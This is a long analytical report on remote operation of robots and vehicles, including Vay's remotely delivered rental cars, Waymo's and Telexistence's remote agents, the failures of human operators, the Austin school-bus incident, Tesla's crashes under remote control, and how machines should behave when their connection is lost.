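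Avoiding travel saves the most when the worker is a specialist. In October 2026 Honda demonstrated a remotely operated robot with human-like hands, which it hopes experts will use for equipment maintenance and disaster response (Ubergizmo, *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026*, 2026). If an engineer costs $100 an hour and travels five hours each way for a one-hour repair, the visit costs $1,100 before fares. Doing the repair remotely would cost $300 even if it took three hours, but that excludes the robot, which someone has to buy and keep on site for repairs that may be rare. Honda's machine was a stationary prototype, and when the company introduced the project in 2021 it expected practical use in the 2030s.

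In a hot cell the comparison hardly arises, because nobody can work inside one at any wage.

### Vay's rental cars

Vay's customers in Las Vegas request an electric car through an app. An operator at a desk with a steering wheel, pedals and screens drives the empty car to them, at no more than 25 mph, according to The Hustle's *The weird way this rental startup delivers its cars*. The customer then drives it for up to 12 hours and can hand it back to an operator at the end.

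The service started in January 2024, and Vay (2025) counted 17,000 trips in the first 18 months, or about 31 a day. Vay (2026) announced that the total had passed 60,000 by late April 2026 and that the fleet had reached 175 cars. *In this edition*, a Vay newsletter from that summer, put the total above 100,000. That implies roughly 440 to 740 trips a day since April, or about two and a half to four per car if the fleet had stayed the same size. Not every trip involves remote driving, because customers can also walk to a parked car and park it themselves afterwards.

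The tariff in Vay's *Help & FAQ* gives the following price for a trip of 15 minutes and 5 miles:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Base fare | $0.99 |
| 15 minutes at $0.25 | $3.75 |
| 5 miles at $0.60 | $3.00 |
| Remote delivery | $2.99 |
| Total | $10.73 |

The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported a price of $5.25 for much the same trip under an earlier tariff of 35 cents a minute, so the price with delivery has about doubled. Vay promises to be at least 50% cheaper than ride-hailing, but it guarantees this only when customers collect and park the car themselves, which requires no remote driver.

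Vay doesn't publish the labour cost of a delivery, but a rough estimate is possible. Customers wait less than 10 minutes on average. If the operator drives for 8 minutes at $30 an hour, the labour costs $4, which is more than the $2.99 delivery fee. If an operator also spends 8 minutes collecting the car, labour costs $8, leaving $2.73 of the fare for the car, electricity, insurance and other expenses. If the operator instead takes the car straight from one customer to the next, each trip needs only one remote drive, and $6.73 is left. The business therefore depends heavily on having enough customers close together.

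Long rentals are much better for Vay. A customer who drives for an hour, covers 20 miles and parks for two hours pays $42.98 including delivery, while the operator still works for 8 minutes. Labour is 9% of that price, compared with 37% for the short trip. The Hustle reported in 2025 that about half of Vay's trips included a stop with the car parked.

While a Vay customer drives, the remote operator can move other cars, so one operator could serve about three cars if trips last 15 minutes and more than 20 if rentals last three hours. Vay achieves this ratio without self-driving software because its customers drive themselves. This is a good business idea but a poor precedent for remotely driven taxis, whose operators would have to drive the whole way.

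In Vay's *CEO Insights*, chief executive Thomas von der Ohe compared a price of $1 to $2 a mile for Vay's rentals with $2.50 to $3.50 for robotaxis. The rental price does not account for the customer's work driving the car. Under the tariff above, the short trip costs $2.15 a mile including delivery, which is above von der Ohe's range for rentals.

Prices are also weak evidence of costs while investors are paying for growth. Vay had raised more than $200 million by January 2026, according to its press pack (Vay, 2026). Even at $20 a trip, 100,000 trips would have brought in only $2 million. Vay announced that the ride-hailing company Grab had agreed to invest $60 million, with another $350 million depending partly on revenue, the number of US cities covered and safety standards.

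Vay now has driverless competitors in its main market. Waymo opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2026 (Carscoops, *The City That Never Sleeps Now Has Taxi Drivers That Don't Need*, 2026), and Motional began driverless rides there with Uber in December (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). Von der Ohe expects robotaxis and rentals to coexist, with robotaxis used for short trips and rentals for errands and days out. The labour costs support that view, since Vay's operators are most expensive on short trips. But he also plans to replace remote driving with software step by step, starting with highways and "low-speed summoning", and a car that can be summoned without a driver would do much of what Vay's operators do now.

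### Operators in the Philippines

Vay employs its Las Vegas operators locally. Other companies have moved remote work abroad, as an older article in MIT Technology Review suggested they might. The article showed an 1,800-mile range around outsourcing centres, beyond which delay would make robots harder to control. Manila is about that far from Tokyo and nearly four times that distance from San Francisco.

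Half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work overseas, while the other six companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned employ no overseas agents. Waymo's overseas agents need a local driving licence but not a US one, which Markey's office considers a safety risk. Waymo checks every agent's driving record, criminal record and colour vision, and only a US-based team handles collisions and coordination with emergency services.

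Waymo hasn't disclosed what it pays its overseas agents. Philippine call-centre workers earn $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with $2,866 in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). If an overseas agent costs $5 an hour instead of $30, and 35 of the 70 agents on duty are overseas, Waymo saves about $7.7 million a year, or 37 cents a ride. That saving seems modest given how much political trouble the practice has brought the company. Time zones may be part of the reason Waymo uses overseas agents, because midnight in San Francisco is mid-afternoon in Manila.

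Lower wages save much more per machine when each machine needs more help. A $25 hourly pay gap saves $25 per machine-hour if each operator handles one machine, but only 58 cents if each handles 43.

Telexistence, a Tokyo start-up, relies on cheap remote labour. Its robots restock drinks in the chilled back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores, and the company has begun piloting them in 7-Eleven stores. About 60 people at Astro Robotics, a Manila company, monitor the robots around the clock, according to a Rest of World report quoted by Human Progress. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it.

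Each operator handles up to 50 robots, and people step in about 4% of the time, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which summarises the same report. In 2022 Telexistence told the South China Morning Post that the robots could work without help 98% of the time, so people seem to intervene about twice as often as the company first suggested.

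The newer figures are hard to reconcile. Fifty robots that each need help 4% of the time would keep two people busy on average. The robots may not all work at once, or the 4% may be a share of attempts rather than time. If 60 people is the whole staff, about 14 are on duty at any moment, or one for about every 21 stores.

The operators of Telexistence's robots earn about $250 to $315 a month, or $1.44 to $1.82 an hour for a 40-hour week. At the top of that range, 60 operators cost $18,900 a month, or about $2 per store per day. According to the company, each robot replaces one to three hours of store work a day. If the same operators cost $30 an hour, the bill would be about $34 per store per day, and each hour of shelf-stacking saved would cost $11 to $34 in remote labour alone. At its present staffing, the business seems to depend on the wage gap, and without it Telexistence would have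 to let each operator handle many more robots.

### New jobs or cheaper ones

Astro Robotics founder Juan Paolo Villonco says the work brings technology jobs to the Philippines without making people move abroad. In Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023), Villonco described training staff in virtual reality and moving them on to technical support, engineering and robotics research. The company had just over 30 employees then and has roughly doubled since. The wider industry also gives some grounds for optimism, as Fortune reported that Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled over a decade, to about 2 million, even as companies started using AI for customer service.

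Robot supervision is unlikely to create jobs on that scale. FamilyMart had about 16,000 stores in Japan in 2022. If every store had a robot, Astro Robotics would need 3,200 employees at its present ratio of one to every five stores. If each operator on duty handled 50 robots, it would need about 1,300. The employer also profits when better software lets one person handle more robots, and operators' recordings help improve that software.

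Outsource Accelerator lists cybersickness (nausea caused by virtual reality) and job insecurity among the risks of teleoperation work. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center in Manila says technology firms are in a "race to the bottom" for cheap labour. Vay's certified drivers can earn about 14 to 17 times as much per hour as the Manila operators, although they drive continuously and live in a much more expensive country.

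Telexistence's operators in Manila earn about as much as call-centre agents, and slightly less than the national median of about $325 a month. Fortune (2024) reported that remote cashiers in the Philippines, who greet restaurant customers by video, earned $3.75 an hour, or about $600 a month. These cashiers still cost restaurants only about a tenth as much as staff on site, so employers could evidently pay operators considerably more and still save money.

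Remote labour may also hold down wages in Japan. Villonco says that shelf-stackers there are hard to find and expensive to hire. Normally such a shortage would push up pay or persuade the government to admit more foreign workers. Remote labour relieves the shortage without either, which helps the stores but weakens the position of the people who might have done the job. A Filipino who moved to Tokyo would be entitled to the local minimum wage, but one who operates a robot from Manila is not. On the other hand, many people cannot get a visa or don't want to leave their families, and their realistic alternative may be a job in another call centre.

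### Is it a cheaper route than full autonomy?

Hardware costs partly support the claim, often made by advocates of teleoperation, that it makes robots useful sooner and more cheaply because a person supplies the intelligence. Vay uses four external cameras and no lidar, the laser sensors that many robotaxis carry. But Vay also plans to build its autonomous system mainly around cameras, so the saving isn't specific to remote driving. A robot arm needs the same motors and grippers whether a person or software controls it, and a remote operator also needs a headset or a control station.

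Remote work is also likely to be slower. Honda's operators judge distances through cameras and lack a natural sense of touch, which is why the company is adding software to correct the robot's grip. Delay slows precise movements further, as MacKenzie and Ware's mouse experiment showed. Few published studies measure how much a remote worker gets done in a full shift compared with someone on site. Telexistence's one to three hours a day is a company figure and may depend more on how many drinks a store sells than on the robot's speed.

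If a remote task takes *k* times as long as the same task on site, remote labour is cheaper only when the remote hourly wage is less than 1/*k* of the hourly cost of on-site labour, including travel. A remote worker paid $3.75 an hour could take almost eight times as long as an on-site worker paid $30 an hour and still cost less, excluding the cost of the robot.

The robot is often the larger expense. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit carries 25-pound baskets at a Schaeffler car-parts factory in South Carolina. It costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job there pays $20, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. Digit works autonomously, but its price gives an idea of what a remotely operated humanoid might cost:

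| Arrangement | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Entry-level worker on site, pay only | $20 |
| Digit, working autonomously | $10 to $25 |
| Similar robot, one $30 operator for ten robots | $13 to $28 |
| Similar robot, one $3.75 operator each | $14 to $29 |
| Similar robot, one $30 operator each | $40 to $55 |

The calculation generously assumes that a remotely operated robot works as fast as the others. Even so, for ordinary factory work, giving each humanoid its own US operator would cost at least twice as much as hiring a person. This arrangement could make sense only where the work is dangerous, hard to reach or very brief. Using an offshore operator for each robot would cost about as much as using one US operator for every ten.

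For taxis the gap is wider. A remote driver who costs $30 an hour and averages 15 to 20 mph adds $1.50 to $2 of labour to every mile, compared with about 9 cents for Waymo's remote assistants at the same wage. Waymo's figure leaves out the many years of software spending that made it possible, and a new company would have to pay to develop its own software. But for a company whose cars already drive themselves, going back to one driver per car would be extremely expensive.

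Teleoperation's cost advantage is clearest in work that is short or keeps changing. Before Digit starts at a new site, Agility's engineers map the area and configure each task. A skilled operator with a suitable robot might begin the same day. A 40-hour job would cost $1,200 in labour at the illustrative rate, and engineers would struggle to automate an unfamiliar job for that amount.

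## How remote operators fail, and how the safety records compare

Remote operators make the mistakes people make at any desk job, such as misreading a screen, but their work also has more specific problems. Many of them monitor machines that seldom go wrong, or respond to queries from the machines. They often first see a scene when something in it is already difficult, and they see it only through cameras. Video delay makes all of this harder.

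### Long watches and sudden calls

People are bad at watching for rare events. In an experiment published by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1948, people watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and reported whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

Automation creates more of this kind of work. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns people from active controllers into passive supervisors of systems that fail very rarely but critically. When a system fails, a person who has lost track of what it is doing may struggle to find the cause and choose the right response. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

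Air traffic controllers in remote airport towers watch a runway through cameras, much as remote operators monitor vehicles. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, covers six studies of such towers. Researchers have tried to predict controllers' lapses of attention from brain activity and heartbeats, but mostly in simulators. None of the studies reviewed had validated a prediction model on data from live operations, so employers can't yet rely on a sensor to warn them when an operator stops paying attention.

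Waymo's agents don't watch cars continuously, so they may largely avoid this problem, but answering a stream of routine questions creates a related one. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If nearly all the prompts about a certain hazard are false alarms, a remote agent may well start to miss the real ones.

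An operator who is suddenly called on to help also needs time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments in which drivers of partly automated cars had to take back the wheel. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers were generally faster in urgent situations and slower if they had been busy with something else. At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds and 275 metres in 19.79 seconds.

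Those drivers were sitting in the car, and drivers can take hold of the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road on a monitor and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan. Their placements stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgements of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

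A remote agent opening a video feed is in much the same position as those viewers, but real streets are messier than animations. Koopman's estimate of 45 seconds or a minute for a chaotic scene therefore seems plausible, though it goes beyond what the experiment tested.

Researchers have begun to use teleoperation equipment to study how well people understand a vehicle's surroundings when they take control. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* tested 15 licensed drivers as they took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot, which limited their view. The experimenters froze the simulation to ask the drivers what was happening around the car. They also included false alarms, which matter because an operator who has just arrived has to decide whether there is an emergency.

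### Following the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and gave advice that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments, which they knew were reliable, showed it was wrong.

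Students have less at stake than professionals, but automation bias isn't limited to students or old technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnoses. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Approving a ready-made plan is probably the form of remote assistance most prone to this error, because an agent can click "approve" after a glance and, if the software is good, be right nearly every time. As the software improves, the agent also gets less practice at noticing its mistakes.

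### What the cameras leave out

A person in the driver's seat judges distance partly by moving their head, which shifts nearby objects against the background. A remote operator watching through a fixed camera loses this cue because the picture doesn't change when they move. A wide-angle lens can also make obstacles look farther away than they are, and it may be hard to tell where the car's corners are. Without a microphone on the car, the operator can't hear a siren or a bumper scraping a wall.

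The operator also can't feel the car brake, tilt or climb a kerb. This may help explain why harsh braking was one of the most frequent problems in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025). Remote drivers have to judge deceleration from the video and can easily press the brake too hard. They also struggled to anticipate what pedestrians and cyclists would do.

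In that study, 63% of the cases of sharp steering began above 12 mph. This suggests that speed makes remote driving harder but doesn't establish it, because the drivers may have spent most of their time above 12 mph anyway. The other 37% began at or below that speed, so a 12 mph speed cap would not have prevented them.

### Several cars at once

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested what happens when requests from several vehicles arrive together. Twenty-three people helped automated vehicles get past road works, with one to four requests open at a time. They became less able to attend to requests promptly as the number of vehicles rose.

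People could keep their eyes on the main display when handling one request but had to divide their gaze when handling two or more. Their gaze patterns were much the same with two requests as with four, which suggests that much of the disruption comes with the second vehicle. People also differed a lot in how well they coped with four requests, so a control room that sets its limit by the average operator will overload some of its staff.

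Operators who switch between cars can also mix them up, for example by mistaking the traffic light in the previous car's video for the current car's. These mix-ups are probably rarer than slow answers, but a fast wrong answer can do more harm than a slow one if the car is safely stopped while it waits.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened in Austin, Texas, on the clear morning of 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals, and the road had no central divider, so oncoming traffic had to stop too.

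An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo did the same, and nobody crashed.

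This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car stopped correctly and broke the law only after the remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Its stop and its question both pointed towards a school bus, so the case is not a straightforward example of automation bias. The agent may have looked when the flashing lights were dark or when passing traffic hid the stop arms. Seeing other vehicles drive past may also have suggested that the signals were off. These are guesses, and the investigation may find another explanation.

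The wording of the prompt could have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could have meant either that the vehicle was another kind of bus or that its lights were off, and the car had no way to determine which. If the sensor data strongly indicated a school bus, separate questions might have exposed the conflict with the agent's answer.

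The software could in principle have rejected the agent's answer, but it had requested help because its confidence was low. The agent probably had more authority over that decision than Waymo's phrase "just one additional input" suggests.

A driver in the car might not have stopped for longer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, presumably with drivers who could see it directly. Still, a paid agent answering a specific question about the signals should do better than passing traffic.

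The agent in this case worked in Novi, a suburb of Detroit, so the mistake also doesn't show a fault in Waymo's use of overseas staff. It doesn't show that overseas agents are as good as those in the United States, either. A comparison would need error rates for both groups on the same kinds of request.

The software has also wrongly passed school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over a fault that could make them pass a bus after slowing or stopping. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

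According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the Austin school district documented 19 violations, while Waymo said it had received no citations since March. It isn't clear how many of the incidents involved a remote agent. If most did not, retraining agents would not prevent most such incidents.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

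By October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had crashed five times while a remote operator was driving, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla described the crashes in its reports to NHTSA.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
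| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | about 1 mph |

In the first case, a safety monitor in the car asked for support because the software would not move the car forward. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into the fence. In the second, a monitor had asked for help with navigation, and again having a person in the car did not prevent the crash. Neither car had passengers, but the monitor in the first reported minor injuries, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*.

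The Houston car went onto the grass while getting help to leave a dead-end street, then hit the stump as the operator tried to recover it. The Dallas car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and the SUV, and the operator scraped the SUV while edging forward.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is inevitable, because an uneventful takeover produces no crash report. Five crashes would be a failure rate of 5% if Tesla's operators had taken over 100 times, but 0.05% if they had taken over 10,000 times. Electrek acknowledges that Tesla doesn't disclose how many times its operators have taken over.

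The two fastest crashes were just under Tesla's 10 mph cap. Most of the five involved steering close to something solid, where poor depth perception should matter most, although the reports don't establish that it was the cause. The operators also had difficult manoeuvres to do. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post highly critical of Tesla, reports that in four of the five the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. A driver in the seat might have hit the SUV too, but could have got out to look at the gap first.

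Motorhead also found that none of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox described a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. We can learn little from this about the skill of Tesla's operators, because Waymo and Zoox don't normally let their remote staff drive.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The safety evidence is far better for driverless cars than for remotely driven ones. The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places between 2021 and 2024.

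Companies have to report minor bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the raw counts are not comparable. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not road crashes, then used the description of each remaining crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all companies, they judged that only 22% of 736 crashes would have been reported.

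Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. That was 68% below the human rate, which works out to about 4 per million. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven too few miles for a reliable comparison.

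Waymo's own figures cover more driving, with 271 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. Waymo reported that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or worse than average human drivers would have had. It put the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that outsiders can download and check.

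Waymo's researchers have also published peer-reviewed comparisons. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. According to a summary of the research in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An analysis of liability insurance claims, which don't depend on the same crash reports, also found a substantial reduction. Given how well these methods agree, it seems very likely that Waymo's cars have crashed less than average human drivers on the streets where they have mostly operated.

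However, the average driver may not be the right benchmark for a professional remote driver. The figures for average drivers include people who are drunk or half asleep, whereas a company can test its remote drivers for alcohol and limit their hours. Sober, trained remote drivers might also beat the average, or their poor view and delayed controls might cancel out the benefit, but there isn't enough public data to tell.

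Vay's operators drive on public roads every day, so its safety record is a natural one to compare with that of ordinary drivers. If each of its first 100,000 trips had included two miles of remote driving, the total would be 200,000 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, averaged over the cities where it operated, was 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, so average drivers would have had about 0.8 in that distance. Even if Vay had no injury crashes over those miles, that would be very weak evidence that its operators were safer than average. It would need about 770,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its operators' injury crash rate was below the benchmark, and many more to show how far below.

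Tesla's five crashes don't provide a crash rate for its remote operators, because nobody outside the company knows how many times the operators took over or how many miles they drove. Most of the five probably don't meet the institute's standard, which is whether a reasonable person would report the crash to the police, so comparing them with human crash rates would be unfair to Tesla.

### What the crash rates count

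Waymo's record measures the cars and their remote agents together. "Driverless" in these statistics means that nobody was at the wheel, but the cars could still send a question to a remote agent during any of those miles.

Suppose a fleet has 1.3 crashes per million miles. The software alone might have had 1.4, with the agents preventing 0.2 and causing 0.1, or it might have had 3, with the agents preventing 1.8 and causing 0.1. Removing the agents would barely change the crash rate in the first case but would more than double it in the second.

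The first possibility is probably closer to the truth for collisions that happen within a second or two, because an agent who isn't watching cannot prevent them. Remote help could matter more indirectly, by letting a car stop at a confusing junction and request advice. Without agents, engineers would have to let the car proceed without advice or leave it standing there, and either choice could change the crash rate. To separate the agents' contribution from the software's, Waymo would need to disclose at least how often crashes occurred during or shortly after a remote session, and what the software would have done without the advice.

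Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. They include neither the Waymo that passed the school bus nor the incidents that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026.

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already imposed a restriction after the incidents in May, and Waymo had resumed freeway rides only in late July.

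This time the department declared an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The ban covers driverless testing as well as rides, and will last until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

A car that drives among people working on foot behind the cones of a freeway closure puts them at risk, but it counts as a crash only if it hits someone. Waymo's main comparison also left out freeways. Waymo explained in the edition covering driving to December 2025 that its human benchmarks include only surface streets, so a strong record in the city is weak evidence of safety on freeways.

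Human drivers also stray into work zones, and judging the software fairly would require knowing how often they do so per mile. The department could reasonably act without that figure because the same error had returned after a fix. Such errors are more likely to recur when cars share software, since every car has the same weakness. But one good update can also improve the whole fleet overnight, which no training course can do for human drivers.

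The incidents are a good reason to keep this software off freeways for now, but they are weak evidence for remote driving there. A remote driver would probably have recognised the closure. At 65 mph, though, the car would travel about 15 metres during half a second of delay, and 79 metres in the 2.72 seconds that someone who was only monitoring might take to step in. A driver in the car would have a better chance of reacting in time than either of them.

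### Work where distance protects people

The safety case for remote control is much simpler when the place itself is dangerous. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so an operator who moves from half a metre away to five metres receives 99% less, even without the shielding of a hot cell. If a bomb explodes while a robot is examining it, the blast destroys the robot instead of killing a technician. A remote operator is far safer than someone working by hand, even if the work is slower and clumsier.

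Remote control does not protect operators who stay close to the machine. In American coal mines, people commonly steer large cutting machines with a handheld remote while standing a few metres away. The remote lets them stand farther from the cutting face, but it also allows them to stand beside a moving machine in a narrow tunnel. Such machines fatally crushed or struck more than 30 miners between 1984 and 2014, according to the federal mine-safety regulator, which then required sensors that stop a machine when someone gets too close.

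The benefit also shrinks if people often have to go in to rescue the robot. If a robot replaces ten trips into a dangerous area but needs one rescue, it has avoided nine trips, and the rescue may be riskier than the original work. None of this evidence applies directly to robotaxis, because pedestrians and cyclists are still on the road when the driver is remote.

### Reducing operators' mistakes

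Practice helps with remote driving. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, interventions were significantly more common among drivers with less than 200 km of experience, or about ten hours at an average of 20 km/h. More experienced drivers described following rules such as braking early, and they used visual aids to estimate braking distance. Some of the improvement could be due to weaker drivers leaving the job, but practice probably made a difference too.

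Training helps less with automation bias. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues warned people specifically about the errors that automated aids encourage. Those people followed fewer wrong recommendations, but they were no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to mention. One possible remedy, listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is to help people form accurate expectations of a system. For remote agents, that could mean regularly showing them scenes that the company's own software has misread.

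A better interface can reduce the work each vehicle requires. In the road-works experiment, people could handle more vehicles at a given workload with a path-planning tool than by guiding the vehicles by hand or placing waypoints. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) argues for short commands such as "bypass from left", which take much less time than steering the car past an obstacle. But people may look at the scene less when the task is easier, so designers should measure wrong answers as well as speed.

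The operator's view is the obvious thing to improve in remote driving. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes a field test in which participants drove a full-size vehicle around an obstacle course three times, with a different display each time. The experimenters counted collisions. They also measured how far from a marked line the drivers stopped, which tests whether drivers can tell where the front of the vehicle is. That skill could have helped Tesla's operators in Dallas. Most participants were university students, and they drove on a closed course in good weather, so any benefit would still need testing with professionals on real streets.

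There is reasonable evidence for limiting operators' workload. In the road-works experiment, response times worsened as requests accumulated, and in the earlier drone research, operators performed worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Mackworth's results also support short watches, since most of the decline came within the first hour. The best shift length for a robotaxi control room is still uncertain and probably differs between agents who answer questions and operators who watch a screen.

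A second person didn't reduce errors in the same 2000 experiment, where pairs missed as many unflagged problems as individuals did and followed as many wrong recommendations. If two agents each give a wrong answer once in 100 requests and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. But their errors won't be independent if both see the same blurred video and the same badly worded question. The second agent should therefore answer without seeing the first answer, preferably using video from another camera or a later part of the recording.

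Waymo would need a second check only for answers that let the car move. If an agent wrongly says that a school bus has active signals, the car waits a little longer, but if the agent wrongly says that it doesn't, the car may drive past children who are crossing the road. If 1,000 answers a day needed a second check and each check took 20 seconds, the extra work would take about five and a half hours a day and cost roughly $170 at $30 an hour.

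## Lost connections and hijacked controls

Even a rested, well-trained operator cannot control a machine that has lost its connection. The machine has to detect the loss, continue or stop, reach a minimal risk condition, and then wait for the link to return or for someone to fetch it.

Engineers usually detect a lost link with a timer. The operator's station sends the machine a short message many times a second, and each message restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, the machine treats the link as lost. The timer has to be on the machine because a remote stop command couldn't get through a lost link. The system should also track the age of each video frame, because a frozen picture of an empty road looks just like live video of one.

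A timer that stops the machine when its connection drops causes false alarms if it is too short and lets the machine run on without control if it is too long. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen, 2025) measured delays on two Danish mobile networks on drives around Copenhagen. On one network, 0.35% of data packets to the car took more than 100 milliseconds in the city centre, but only 0.001% took more than 500 milliseconds. With a 100-millisecond timer, the car would often stop for delays that were about to end, but with a 500-millisecond timer, it would travel about 7 metres at 50 km/h before reacting.

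How long a machine can continue after losing its connection depends on what its software can do alone. A remotely driven car without self-driving software can't continue, because nobody is steering. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars can drive on until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars stop if they lose contact while getting help, partly so that staff don't lose track of the fleet.

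When the link returns, the machine must discard commands that arrive late, since "turn left" may have been meant for the previous junction. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands for this reason. The operator also needs to look at the scene again before the machine moves.

### When stopping is dangerous

| Machine | If it simply stops or loses power | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow robot on a warehouse floor | Usually harmless | Stay where it is |
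| Car in a live lane | Vehicles behind may hit it | Pull over |
| Drone with rotors | It falls | Hover, then land or fly back while the battery lasts |
| Surgical instrument inside a patient | A rigid one may tear tissue, and a limp one may release a blood vessel | Hold still with limited force until the bedside team takes over |
| Humanoid robot | It falls over, perhaps onto someone | Crouch before cutting the power |
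| Boat in open water | It drifts | Hold its position, clear of other traffic |

These differences complicate the local emergency stop, a button on or near the machine that works without the network. On many factory machines, the button cuts the power at once. A standing humanoid would fall if its power were cut, so the button should trigger a controlled crouch first. The person who pressed it then has to trust the software for another second or two, which is a problem if the software is at fault.

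Many designs for remotely driven cars have the car brake to a standstill when the link fails. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this using about 186,000 moments from drone recordings of vehicles following one another on a straight city street. In each simulation, the vehicle in front lost its link and braked, and the driver behind reacted after a set delay. The ranges below come from two different models of how that driver brakes.

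| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |

These results are not crash rates, because the simulation included only cars that already had someone close behind, counted many moments from the same drives, and did not model how often links fail. Two seconds is also a cautious figure meant to cover nearly all drivers, so a typical driver would probably do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that braking is always safe. The driver behind gets no warning because a lost connection is invisible from outside the car.

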